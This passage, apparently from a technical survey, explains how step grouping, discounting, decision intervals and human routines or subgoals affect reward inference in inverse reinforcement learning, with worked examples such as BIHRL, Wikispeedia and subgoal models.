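The same cancellation works for any part of a path. A block of steps has the probability exp(reward in the block + V(end) − V(start)). It would have the same probability if the person chose the whole block in one decision from all possible blocks of that length, valuing each by its reward plus the soft value of the state where it ends. So under any candidate reward function, the demonstration has the same probability whether the learner counts it as ten decisions, two or one. Nachum and colleagues prove the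 underlying identity for any sequence of actions, including ones the person would rarely choose, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) applies it to stretches of text from language models.

Nachum and colleagues' identity includes a discount factor, which shrinks the logarithms of later choice probabilities along with the later rewards. An ordinary likelihood gives every choice full weight, so regrouping is exact only when the discount factor is 1.

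### Optimal values, missing blocks and chance

The result depends on soft values. Suppose a corridor has ten side doors that all lead to room B, with room A at the far end. Walking carries no penalty, and the room the person prefers is worth one unit more than the other. The person walks past all ten doors and enters A. Of the eleven possible paths, one leads to A and ten lead to B. The table uses these same eleven paths throughout and gives the odds in favour of "prefers A" over "prefers B" at β = 1.

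| How the learner divides the walk | Soft values | Optimal Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among eleven paths | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Two choices, with five doors each | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Ten choices, with one door each | 6.0 | 83 |

The last column grows because an optimal Q-value assumes perfect choices from the next step on. Someone who prefers B loses nothing by passing the first nine doors, since they are assumed to take the tenth, so under the model they pass each of the nine half the time. Someone who prefers A passes each door 73% of the time. Every door therefore adds evidence, even though under the Boltzmann model a person who waits for the tenth door may well miss it. Nachum and colleagues describe a related problem in learning algorithms, where updates over several steps are unsound with optimal values because the rewards that follow a mistake do not correspond to those values.

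Cundy and Filan use a "self-consistent" Q-value, which assumes that the person will keep making mistakes at the same rate. In this corridor, it reduces the odds for ten choices from 83 to about 8. The odds still depend on the grouping, because the self-consistent Q-value lacks the bonus that soft values give to states with several good continuations.

The groupings agree on 6.0, but if the person simply chose between two rooms, the odds should be 2.7. The maximum entropy model gives a higher figure because it counts the ten doors as ten alternatives to A, which is the duplicates problem again.

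Leaving out some blocks also changes the result. A learner whose list of routines contains only "go to A" and "take the first door" gets odds of 2.7, because the other nine paths are no longer in the denominator. The cancellation requires the list to include every possible sequence of steps, and realistic lists are much shorter.

Random outcomes cause a different problem. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the original maximum entropy model and its causal successor are identical when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are random, the formula for whole paths needs an extra term for the environment's dynamics, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. If that term multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along the path, the model gives too much probability to risky actions.

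For example, a person can take the stairs, worth 0, or wait for a lift, which is equally likely to turn out to be worth 2 or −2. Someone who compares expected values would take the lift half the time. In the path model, the lift has a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻², or 3.76, against 1 for the stairs, so the model predicts that the person takes the lift 79% of the time. If people actually take it half the time, a learner using this model infers that they dislike lifts by 1.3 units.

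*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the error to the assumption that the person can partly control chance events. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same bias from the definition of entropy. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's choices, so it excludes the environment's "bonus entropy", as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls it.

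The causal model corrects the bias, but steps still cannot be regrouped freely. The model values an action using the average soft value of the possible next states. The state that actually follows usually has a higher or lower value than that average, so the intermediate values generally do not cancel along a single path. The multi-step identity in *Trust-PCL* (2017) therefore holds only as an average over outcomes. Grouping steps also changes behaviour, because committing to a fixed block of movements removes the option to give up on a lift that fails to arrive.

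### Discounting a routine that takes time

When the learner discounts future rewards, the number of steps it divides a demonstration into matters even if the person makes only one choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives after a routine is weighted by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if the learner treats the routine as ten steps, and by 0.9 if it treats the routine as one.

Suppose a person is equally likely to eat a biscuit now, with a known value of 3.5, or to make tea, which takes ten steps. A learner that counts all ten steps infers that the tea is worth 10.0. One that counts the routine as a single step infers 3.9, which is too low by a factor of about 2.6. If every routine took equally long, this error would scale all the delayed rewards by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. But suppose the person is equally likely to make coffee, which takes three steps, or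 tea, which takes ten. The tea must then be worth 2.1 times as much to them as the coffee, but a learner that counts each routine as one step infers that they are worth the same.

The correction comes from semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions can last for different lengths of time. An option o that lasts k steps has the value

$$Q(s,o) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right]$$

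where V(s_k) is the value of the state in which the option ends. Rewards inside the routine keep their usual discounts, and everything afterwards shrinks by γᵏ. If the duration varies, the learner has to average γᵏ over the possible durations and cannot just insert the average duration. A routine that takes five or fifteen steps with equal probability has an average discount of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for one that always takes ten.

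The formula requires the time at which each reward arrived. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that is given only the time between decisions and the reward at the end of each interval. The standard formula gives the first of these rewards full weight, however long the interval was. De Asis and Sutton discount that reward too, by the time that passed before it arrived. With equal intervals, this multiplies every total by the same factor and doesn't change the best policy, but it matters when intervals vary.

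They also express the discount per second, which lets a program convert it to any time step. For a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds, a factor of 0.5 per second is about 0.98 per step. For a robot that takes one reading a second, 0.98 per step would be 0.98 per second, a much weaker discount.

### Time steps and control frequency

Most experiments on time-step length concern ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards and learns how to act. They do not measure how the time step affects an inferred reward.

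*Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that repeat each action for k steps. It uses the semi-Markov correction, which sums the discounted rewards over those k steps and discounts the value of what follows by γᵏ. Metelli and colleagues write that frequent decisions allow more possible policies, but each action then has so little effect that a program needs more data to tell good actions from bad ones. De Asis and Sutton cite earlier work in which the values of all the actions in a state converge as the time step approaches zero, which also implies that good actions become harder to identify.

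Because of this shrinking difference, a value of β only makes sense together with the time step for which someone chose or estimated it. Suppose a learner divides each step of the first corridor into ten small ones, so that a small step in the wrong direction loses 0.1 units. A hundred small steps towards A still give odds of e¹⁰ in favour of A, because each contributes e⁰·¹. But under the model with β = 1, the person now takes the right direction only 52.5% of the time, and an unbroken walk has a probability of about one in 10²⁸. A designer might raise β until each small step again has a 73% chance of being right. This would make an unbroken walk more probable, but it would also raise the odds in favour of A to e¹⁰⁰.

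Recordings from different laboratories often have different time steps. Burns, Yu and colleagues trained programs on data with mixed time steps in three simulated control tasks (*Offline Reinforcement Learning at Multiple Frequencies*, 2022). Each update of a standard algorithm passes value back by one step, so information about a distant reward spreads more slowly through finely divided data. In a pendulum swing-up task, the average Q-values at different frequencies grew at different speeds but converged by the end of training, so the earlier differences did not reflect different true values.

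Their remedy makes each update span more steps in the finer data, so that every update covers the same amount of time. This raised the average score from 53 to 78 on the pendulum and from 15 to 27 on a kitchen task. On a door-opening task, the average success rate rose from 75% to 93%, almost entirely because it rose from 6% to 88% at the finest time step. It fell slightly at two of the three coarser steps. The failures this remedy addresses come from the learning algorithm, so they could also occur in a reward learner that trains on mixed recordings with the same kind of update, even if its model of the demonstrator were correct.

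De Asis and Sutton tested their change to the discount on a simulated motor that had to reach a target position. The target interval was 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with random variation. After both versions were tuned, discounting by elapsed time never did worse than the standard formula and sometimes did significantly better, especially at longer intervals.

### When nobody observes the interval between decisions

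Economics provides direct evidence that the assumed interval between decisions changes the inferred reward. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to estimate people's costs and preferences from records of their decisions, which is reward inference. Most of these models set the interval between decisions equal to the interval between records. Hong, Li and Wang (2015), in *Estimation of dynamic discrete models from time aggregated data*, show that when the two intervals differ, it becomes difficult to identify how states change. For example, a shop found open at every yearly inspection may never have closed, or may have closed and reopened between inspections every year.

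Blevins (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, treats the frequency of decisions as something to estimate, using a model in which opportunities to decide arrive at random moments at an average rate λ. Blevins applies the model to a dataset that the economist John Rust used in 1987, which contains monthly mileage readings for 162 buses and the months in which a manager replaced their engines. From the manager's behaviour, Blevins infers the cost of running a high-mileage engine and the cost of replacing it.

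| | One decision a month on average | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 1 (assumed) | 0.032 |
| Mileage cost (standard error) | 0.533 (0.052) | 1.257 (0.285) |
| Replacement cost (standard error) | 8.081 (0.393) | 8.072 (1.345) |

The estimated rate corresponds to one decision about every 31 months, and using it more than doubles the inferred cost of mileage. If the manager considered each bus every month, every month without a new engine would be a decision to keep the old one. A manager with high mileage costs would not keep old engines so often, so the model infers a low cost. If the manager rarely considered replacing the engine, the same delays are compatible with a high cost. A statistical test strongly rejects the assumption of monthly decisions (p = 0.00002). That assumption also made the estimate look too precise, since the standard error of the mileage cost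 is more than five times larger when the rate is treated as unknown.

Estimating the rate requires added assumptions, because the data don't record decisions to keep an engine. Blevins assumes, for example, that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage and that random influences have the distribution that produces the Boltzmann formula. The estimate is sensitive to these assumptions. Allowing different decision rates for low and high mileage gives a mileage cost of 1.711, although this version does not fit significantly better (p = 0.19). In simulations where the assumptions held, with 200 buses and a true mileage cost of 2.00, the average estimate was 2.09, even with only one record every eight months.

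A wrong interval can also spoil predictions about new situations. Blevins and Kim (2021), in *Nested Pseudo Likelihood Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, simulated five firms that could enter or leave a market at random moments, on average once per period. They fitted a conventional model in which every firm decides exactly once per period. When the firms had no effect on each other's profits, the true cost of entry was 1.00 and the conventional model's average estimate was 2.40. A likely reason is that random timing gives a firm no opportunity to decide in about 37% of periods, and the conventional model treats each of these as a decision not to enter or leave. With a subsidy, the correct model predicted 5.6% more active firms, and the conventional model predicted 20.4% more.

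When the firms did compete, the conventional model also underestimated how much they harmed each other, at 0.26 instead of 1.00 in one experiment. Suppose one firm enters an empty market early in the year, and a second firm then stays out because of the competition. A model based only on the market at the start and end of the year treats the second firm as having stayed out of an empty market, and so attributes its decision to a high cost of entry. Part of this error comes from the order of decisions rather than their number, because the conventional model also assumes that all the firms decide at the same time.

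## People who plan with routines

Someone who follows a routine considers few alternatives and makes few decisions, but a flat learner overestimates the number of each. Cundy and Filan gave an early description of this problem in 2018. In their example, a person crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi, because both have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but the person never considers it, so a learner should not infer from a taxi ride that they like sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan's method, Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning (BIHRL), accounts for such routines when inferring a reward.

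### A familiar route

Suppose a driver goes home by a familiar route that crosses six cells, although a direct route crosses four. Each cell has a penalty of 1, so the penalties total 6 and 4. A learner that models the driver as comparing both routes on every trip, with β = 1, gives the familiar route a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12.

Consider a false reward that assigns no cost to entering two cells on the familiar route. Both routes then have a total cost of 4, and the familiar one has a probability of 0.5. Each trip therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the false reward by about 4.2, so the learner assigns it a higher probability the longer it observes the driver. Five trips favour it by about 1,300 to 1.

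If the familiar route is the only one in the driver's choice set, the driver takes it with probability 1 under either reward, so the five trips don't change the learner's belief about which reward is correct.

Usually the learner doesn't know which routes the driver knows. Suppose it allows a 1% chance that the driver knows only the familiar route. Five trips then have a probability of about 0.010 under the true reward and 0.041 under the false one, so the odds in favour of the false reward are about 4 rather than 1,300. After ten trips the odds are 1.1, because habit explains the record far better than ten separate choices do. Even a small allowance for habit prevents most of the error, but it leaves the learner undecided between the two rewards.

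Other journeys can settle whether the two disputed cells carry a penalty. Suppose the driver knows two routes to the shops. The first has a total penalty of 4. The second passes through the disputed cells, and its total penalty is 5 under the true reward, or 3 if those cells carry none. Each time the driver takes the first route, the odds in favour of the true reward rise by a factor of 2.7.

### Adding up the explanations

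In BIHRL, the driver chooses with Boltzmann probability among all the single moves and some longer options. An option's own policy is either deterministic or a Boltzmann policy with a higher β than the choice among options, which represents a well-practised skill. The likelihood is a sum over every sequence of options that could have produced the recorded moves:

$$P(D \mid R, \omega) = \sum_i P(D \mid O_i) \prod_k \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s_{ik}, o_{ik}))}{\sum_{o' \in \omega} \exp(\beta\, Q(s_{ik}, o'))}$$

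Here ω is the choice set and O_i is one possible sequence of options. The first factor is the probability that this sequence produces exactly the recorded moves. The product has one term for each option o_ik the driver would have chosen and the state s_ik in which they would have chosen it. Q is the self-consistent value.

Suppose the familiar route is a routine that starts only at the driver's office, where the driver picks it with probability 0.2, and each of its six moves would have probability 0.4 as a separate choice. The routine contributes 0.2 to the sum and the six separate choices contribute 0.4⁶, or 0.004, so the learner attributes the trip to the routine with 98% confidence. In the true model, the driver could still take the direct route by choosing four single moves, but any of those choices could go wrong.

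Cundy and Filan compute the sum by listing the sequences of options. They go through the recorded states in order. At each state, they find every option that could start there and reproduce the next stretch of moves. They append that option to each sequence that leads to the current state, multiply the probabilities, and store the result under the state where the option stops. The sequences stored under the last state are the complete explanations of the demonstration.

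These lists grow quickly. If a drive takes ten moves and one routine leads to the destination from anywhere along the way, there are 11 explanations, because the driver could have started the routine at any of ten points or never. A second routine that leads to the halfway point raises the number to 41. If the driver might have a routine leading to every cell on the way, there are 10,946 explanations, and for a drive of twenty moves there are over 165 million. Cundy and Filan say the number grows as n^m when routines can reach each of m landmarks from n other states. They considered discarding unlikely sequences early, but this is safe only if the model of human behaviour is very accurate.

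However, the learner doesn't need the lists. In this model, a choice depends only on the state in which the driver makes it, so all explanations that reach a given state have the same possible continuations. The learner can add their probabilities together before moving on:

$$A_j = \sum_{i<j} \sum_{o \in \omega} A_i \; P(o \mid s_i, R) \; P(\text{moves from } i \text{ to } j \mid o)$$

A₀ is 1, and the total at the last state is the probability of the whole demonstration. A drive of twenty moves contains only 210 stretches to check. *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Giammarino and Paschalidis, 2021) describes learning options from demonstrations as inference in a hidden Markov model, where an unobserved state, here the current option, changes over time and affects what the observer sees. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (2020) computes similar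 running totals forwards and backwards along the demonstration. Neither method infers a reward, but the same arithmetic works in BIHRL.

Computing the Q-values is harder to avoid because they change with both the reward and the choice set. The learner has to solve a new planning problem for every combination of the two that it evaluates. Cundy and Filan found that this step took by far the most computation when they worked with human data.

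### The taxi experiment

Cundy and Filan first tested BIHRL on the simulated taxi driver, who had two routines, each leading to a cell near one of the landmarks. The figure of about 6.7 million candidate rewards matches the number of ordered lists of up to five free cells. Ignoring the order leaves about 68,000 different rewards, still a large number to plan for one by one. The learner therefore sampled them, moving at random between similar rewards and spending more time on the probable ones.

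Both learners inferred the reward from up to five drives. BIHRL, which was given the driver's routines, continued to assign the true reward a high probability as drives were added. The flat learner assigned it a lower and lower probability, as in the example of the familiar route.

In a second test, BIHRL did not know the routines and had to infer them together with the reward. It averaged over possible choice sets:

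$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, P(D \mid R, \omega)$$

The prior P(ω) gave equal weight to all 697 possible sets of up to three routines, with each routine leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five drives, and with the correct β, BIHRL gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the flat learner.

This is a large difference, but the test favoured BIHRL. The simulated driver followed BIHRL's own model of behaviour, and the true pair of routines was among the 697 sets. The prior also excluded the nine cells in the middle of the grid. If the driver's habit had led to one of those cells, BIHRL would have had to explain it with single moves, free cells or the wrong routines, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would have performed.

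### Predicting the targets of Wikispeedia players

The evidence from people comes from Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one random Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The game records the target article, which is the player's goal, so researchers can check an inferred goal against the real one. This is rarely possible with human demonstrations.

Cundy and Filan split thousands of games evenly into a training set and a test set. They gave each click a reward of −1 and the target a reward of 20. The options led to the pages that appeared most often in the training games, starting with United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth. They left out games in which the player used the back button, because the next click would then depend on earlier pages as well as the current one.

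The model fitted the training games best with about 150 options, which roughly halved the negative log-likelihood (lower means a better fit). In the best fit, players chose among options quite unreliably (β = 0.4) but followed them reliably (β = 3). Cundy and Filan interpret this to mean that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly, and knows the rest poorly.

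On the test games, the learner had to use the first few pages of a path to pick the real target over a random page equally far from the player's current position. Guessing would be right half the time. The flat model was right 62% of the time on average, and the model with options 66%. The latter was about as good as an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' texts. Another model by the researchers behind that method, which used hand-built features, was still better than both.

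Overfitting probably doesn't explain the gain. Cundy and Filan took the 150 options from a ranking by frequency, so they fitted only the number of options and β, and they tested on separate games. The gain may not come from routines, however. Pages such as United States and Europe probably have unusually many links, so a player who just prefers well-connected pages would take similar paths. The experiment shows that adding these options helps a learner infer what people want, but it doesn't show that players plan with them.

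### Habit or preference

A routine can also be something the person likes. Cundy and Filan suggest that a free cell might stand for a road the driver enjoys. A driver who passes the workplace because the road is pleasant can leave the same record as one who passes it out of habit. BIHRL then divides probability between the two explanations largely according to its priors.

The distinction matters when someone uses the inferred reward. If people choose subgoals partly to save themselves computation, as Correa and colleagues propose, the familiar route benefits the driver because it takes no thought. A self-driving car doesn't need to spare its passenger that effort, so it should take the direct route unless the passenger likes the familiar road. Telling the driver about the direct route would help separate these cases, since someone who then switches probably didn't know about it. Someone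 who keeps to the familiar route might still be doing so out of habit.

Adding routines to the choice set also makes a model more flexible. A learner that could add any routine could explain each drive by a routine made up of exactly its moves. If that routine were the driver's only option, the drive would have a probability of 1 under every reward, so demonstrations would give no evidence about the reward. BIHRL avoids this by keeping single moves in every choice set. The taxi experiment also limited the number of routines and the places they could lead to. The designer sets these restrictions, and the learner can use the demonstrations only to choose among the explanations that remain.

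Accurate prediction does not show that a learner has separated habits from preferences correctly. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven rewarded or penalised squares, and trained a neural network to represent the demonstrator's way of planning while also inferring the rewards. They then measured how often the result predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved, and how much true reward an optimal planner collected when it pursued the inferred reward. These are the results for a demonstrator who planned optimally:

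| Learner's model of planning | Actions predicted correctly | True reward collected, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, fixed in advance | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network that started close to optimal planning | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network without that starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The network that predicted actions best had inferred an almost useless reward. Because nothing restricted how the demonstrator planned, training could store the regularities of the behaviour in the planner and leave the reward nearly arbitrary. The exact planner predicted actions worst, partly because several actions are often equally good, yet it found the right places to go. So when a method adds routines and then reports better predictions, those predictions don't show that it inferred a better reward. This problem does not affect the Wikispeedia result, because the prediction there was about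 the goal.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and habits. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so a learner that knew exactly what the person would do in every state still couldn't rule out any reward function.

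In the case of the driver, several absurd explanations fit perfectly:

- The driver wants nothing and takes the familiar route whatever the reward is.
- The driver values each move for its own sake and never looks further ahead than the next one.
- The driver dislikes each of those moves and always picks the worst one available.

The first is equivalent to a choice set that contains only the observed routine. Armstrong and Mindermann call it an indifferent planner because it produces the same behaviour for every reward.

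Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit, does not solve the problem here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any reward and planner that fit the behaviour can generate it, so a program that describes them cannot be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the behaviour. The absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum, because a few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of them. A sensible explanation also has to record which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Reversing the sign of its reward and making its planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the driver dislikes everything they actually want.

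Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex, citing the difficulty of measuring human biases and people's disagreements about what counts as rational.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation cannot supply, namely beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. BIHRL makes several of these assumptions. It takes β to be positive, which means the driver tends to prefer better options, and in the taxi world it also fixes the reward for delivering a passenger. The taxi result is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it depends on assumptions of this kind, which more drives could not have replaced.

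The usual Boltzmann assumption is also normative, and routines can violate it in a way that may lead a learner to infer the wrong optimal behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theorem by Skalse and Abate about learners that assume Boltzmann choice. Even with unlimited data, such a learner is guaranteed to find the right optimal behaviour only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. A driver who turns towards the familiar route every day, even when another route is better, does not meet this condition.

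### Learning how people plan

One reply to the impossibility result is to add a few weak assumptions and learn the rest. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks. From 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, their network learned how the demonstrator planned and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.

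The learned planner was tested on twelve simulated demonstrators, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them with Boltzmann noise. The rewards inferred with it led to an average of 89.5% of the maximum reward. The exact planner, which assumed near-optimal behaviour, averaged 71.9% because it scored about 9% on two of the noisy demonstrators, but it beat the learned planner on every demonstrator without noise. Learning the planner is therefore safest when the designer has little idea how people deviate from optimal choice, and wasteful when a simple assumption is nearly right.

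Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to map demonstrations directly to rewards without a planner, using behaviour from tasks with known rewards. The network came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot tasks, it also inferred rewards from demonstrations that were far from optimal. For the taxi driver, this approach would require many drives for which someone already knew which cells were free. It also requires new behaviour to resemble the training data, so it could infer the wrong rewards for a driver who changes jobs and acquires a new routine.

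Known biases can even help a learner infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person separated from two possible rewards by a dangerous hole. A rational person always moves away from the hole, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer, while an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A routine can help in the same way if the learner knows it, since a driver who sets off along the usual road to work reveals the destination early.

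An observer could also keep watching until people outgrow their poor routines. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning and whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed behaviour. In general, the observer can infer only which action the person prefers in each state, not how the rejected actions compare. Stronger guarantees require a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann choice, and depend on how often the person visited each state.

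*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the newest attempt to infer both a reward and a human planning limit, here how far ahead people look, from the same behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues fitted one shared reward and several policies with different planning depths to real-time games in which 52 people crossed a simulated road and 47 drove on a simulated highway. A second network then estimated which depth people used in each situation. The resulting model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing game and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

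However, the inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's, so the better predictions came mainly from the model of planning and are not evidence of a more accurate reward. Kim and colleagues also predicted behaviour better when they trained the reward first and then fitted the depths than when they trained both together.

### Scaling up

Cundy and Filan thought their sampling method could not handle a much larger problem, such as inferring the 150 options in Wikispeedia instead of choosing them by frequency. Even if only 1,000 pages were possible destinations, there would be more than 10¹⁸⁰ sets of 150. They hoped better sampling methods and stronger priors over human routines would help.

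Later methods have made it easier to discover options in long demonstrations. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, learn a reward, a set of options and a policy for choosing among them from unlabelled demonstrations of simulated robots. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which option was active at each step and using those estimates to improve the model, so it never lists the possible sequences or sets of options. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also searches for the options most likely to have produced a demonstration, to reuse them as skills.

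But these methods have a different purpose. Chen and colleagues want a robot to reproduce an expert's behaviour, so they have no reason to treat the expert's routine as a mistake. Their reward can also depend on the active option, so it can assign reward to the habit itself. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) goes further and infers a separate reward for each hidden intention, while subgoal models such as the one in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) divide a demonstration into parts with simple local rewards.

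Researchers can also avoid the inference by recording the options directly. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) had people play capture-the-flag with simulated boats by pressing keys for seven ready-made routines, such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat". From 50 games, they trained one policy to imitate the choice of routines and another to imitate the low-level steering. Against a standard computer opponent, the routine policy won 99 games out of 100 and the steering policy won 2.

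That contrast shows how much easier it is to imitate a long task at the level of routines, but it doesn't show how routines affect the inferred reward. To learn a reward, Crowley and colleagues added random errors to the first policy and assumed that games with more errors were worse. They discarded comparisons that contradicted the true score, and trained the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start. The learned reward followed the true score much more closely than the reward from an earlier method, D-REX. But D-REX used the same policy over routines, so the improvement came from the other changes. They have not yet trained a policy on the learned reward. They used the imitation policy in their three games with real boats on the Charles River, which ended in a win, a loss and a draw.

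Language models can narrow the search for routines. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to write short Python programs, such as "wait for the green light, then go", that could explain a person's recent actions. They then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to programs that predicted the actions correctly. The method predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than competing methods in a gridworld and a household simulator, and it predicted human players about as well as other people did. It could supply the strong prior over routines that Cundy and Filan hoped for. But Jha and colleagues do not infer rewards, so a program for carrying toys to chairs does not indicate whether the person wants the toys there.

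Zandonati and colleagues infer what the demonstrator wants, but their programs include conventions about the order of steps, so the robot may treat a habitual order as part of the task. Listing the sequences of options is no longer an obstacle, and plausible routines are now much easier to propose. None of these methods has yet separated one person's reward from their unknown and inefficient routines in a problem the size of Wikispeedia.

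## Subgoals as local rewards, and the order in which they are reached

Cundy and Filan treat routines as part of how a person plans, and look for one reward that explains everything the person does. Subgoal models instead sort the recorded steps into groups and explain each group by its own very simple reward, usually for reaching a single place.

### Tours and cycles

Suppose someone enters an office, collects a page from the printer and walks to their desk. The desk is four steps from the door, or six by way of the printer, which is three steps from each. A learner tries to explain this route with a reward that depends only on position, using a discount factor of 0.9. If each step spent at the desk has a reward of 1, arriving there is worth 10. At the door, after discounting, the direct walk is worth 6.56 and the walk by way of the printer 5.31. The printer needs a reward of at least 1.71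 to make up the difference. But someone who could collect 1.71 per step at the printer and only 1 per step at the desk would never leave the printer.

The learner can still fit the walk by putting penalties on the direct route. It then infers that the person dislikes that part of the office, and it predicts the same detour on days when they have nothing to print.

A cycle, such as a guard repeatedly walking round four rooms, is even harder to explain. If one room has a higher reward than the others, a guard who reaches it should stay there. If all the rooms have equal rewards, walking is no better than standing still, so the reward doesn't explain why the guard keeps moving. A reward for every clockwise step would work, but it would only list the guard's moves. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, use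 a tour and a cycle of this kind to motivate subgoals. A single reward for either one needs many redundant entries for pairs of states and actions, while a few subgoals can describe the same behaviour.

### One small reward for each subgoal

The model that Šošić and colleagues extended comes from Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Its reward for a subgoal g is a positive constant c at one state and zero everywhere else:

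$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } s = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A person aiming at g chooses actions by the Boltzmann (softmax) rule, with Q-values calculated as if R_g were the only reward. In the office, the printer and the desk each have their own reward. These rewards apply to different steps, so the printer's reward no longer gives the person a reason to stay there once they are aiming at the desk.

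The learner doesn't know how many subgoals there are or which steps belong to each. Michini and How therefore use the Chinese restaurant process, a probability distribution over ways of dividing things into groups. The name comes from a story about customers who enter a restaurant one at a time and tend to join the fuller tables. In this model the customers are recorded steps and each table has one subgoal. Step i joins a group with these probabilities:

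$$P(\text{existing group } j) = \frac{n_j}{i-1+\eta}, \qquad P(\text{new group}) = \frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta}$$

The number of steps already in group j is n_j, and η is the concentration parameter.

Suppose η is 1, and the learner has already assigned ten steps to the printer and four to the desk. Before observing the next action, it gives these two subgoals probabilities of 10/15 and 4/15, and a new subgoal 1/15. If that action has a probability of 0.05 for someone heading to the printer, 0.6 for someone heading to the desk, and 0.3 on average for someone with a new subgoal, the three probabilities become 16%, 75% and 9%.

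The learning program starts with every step in one group. It then alternates between reassigning each step to a group and choosing a new location for each group's subgoal, sampling each choice according to its probability. Michini and How restrict subgoals to states the demonstrator visited, so the program can solve one planning problem for each possible subgoal in advance. On a 20-by-20 grid, this took 15 seconds, and each round after that took 0.2 seconds. Three methods that solve a new planning problem in every round took 1.2 to 3.3 seconds per round.

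The program found all three subgoals of a simulated tour within 100 rounds, although the assignment of some steps that suited more than one subgoal was still uncertain. On a cycle through four places, it found all four, while the three other methods, which all assume a single reward, never settled on a good fit. When the behaviour came from a single reward, the program fitted it as well as the other methods did. However, Michini and How measured the fit on the same steps the program had learned from, so these results do not show how well it predicts behaviour elsewhere.

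### A setting for the number of subgoals

The concentration parameter, η, works as a granularity setting. Before the learner has any behavioural data, the expected number of subgoals in 100 steps is about 1.5 when η is 0.1, 5 when η is 1, and 24 when η is 10.

A clear enough demonstration can override this expectation. For example, the first ten steps of a twenty-step walk might lead to a waypoint and the last ten to the end, with 20 possible locations for a subgoal. The learner compares an explanation with both subgoals to one in which all twenty steps aim at the end. With η = 1, the learner prefers two subgoals if each of the first ten steps is typically more than 5.3 times as probable for someone heading to the waypoint as for someone heading to the end. The threshold is 8.4 if η is 0.01 and 3.4 if η is 100, so a ten-thousandfold change in η changes the threshold by a factor of only 2.5.

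Šošić and colleagues point out that β also affects the number of subgoals, because it determines whether the learner treats a detour as a mistake or as purposeful. With a high β, mistakes are rare, so the learner has to add a subgoal to explain the detour. Raising the constant c has the same effect, since doubling it doubles every Q-value.

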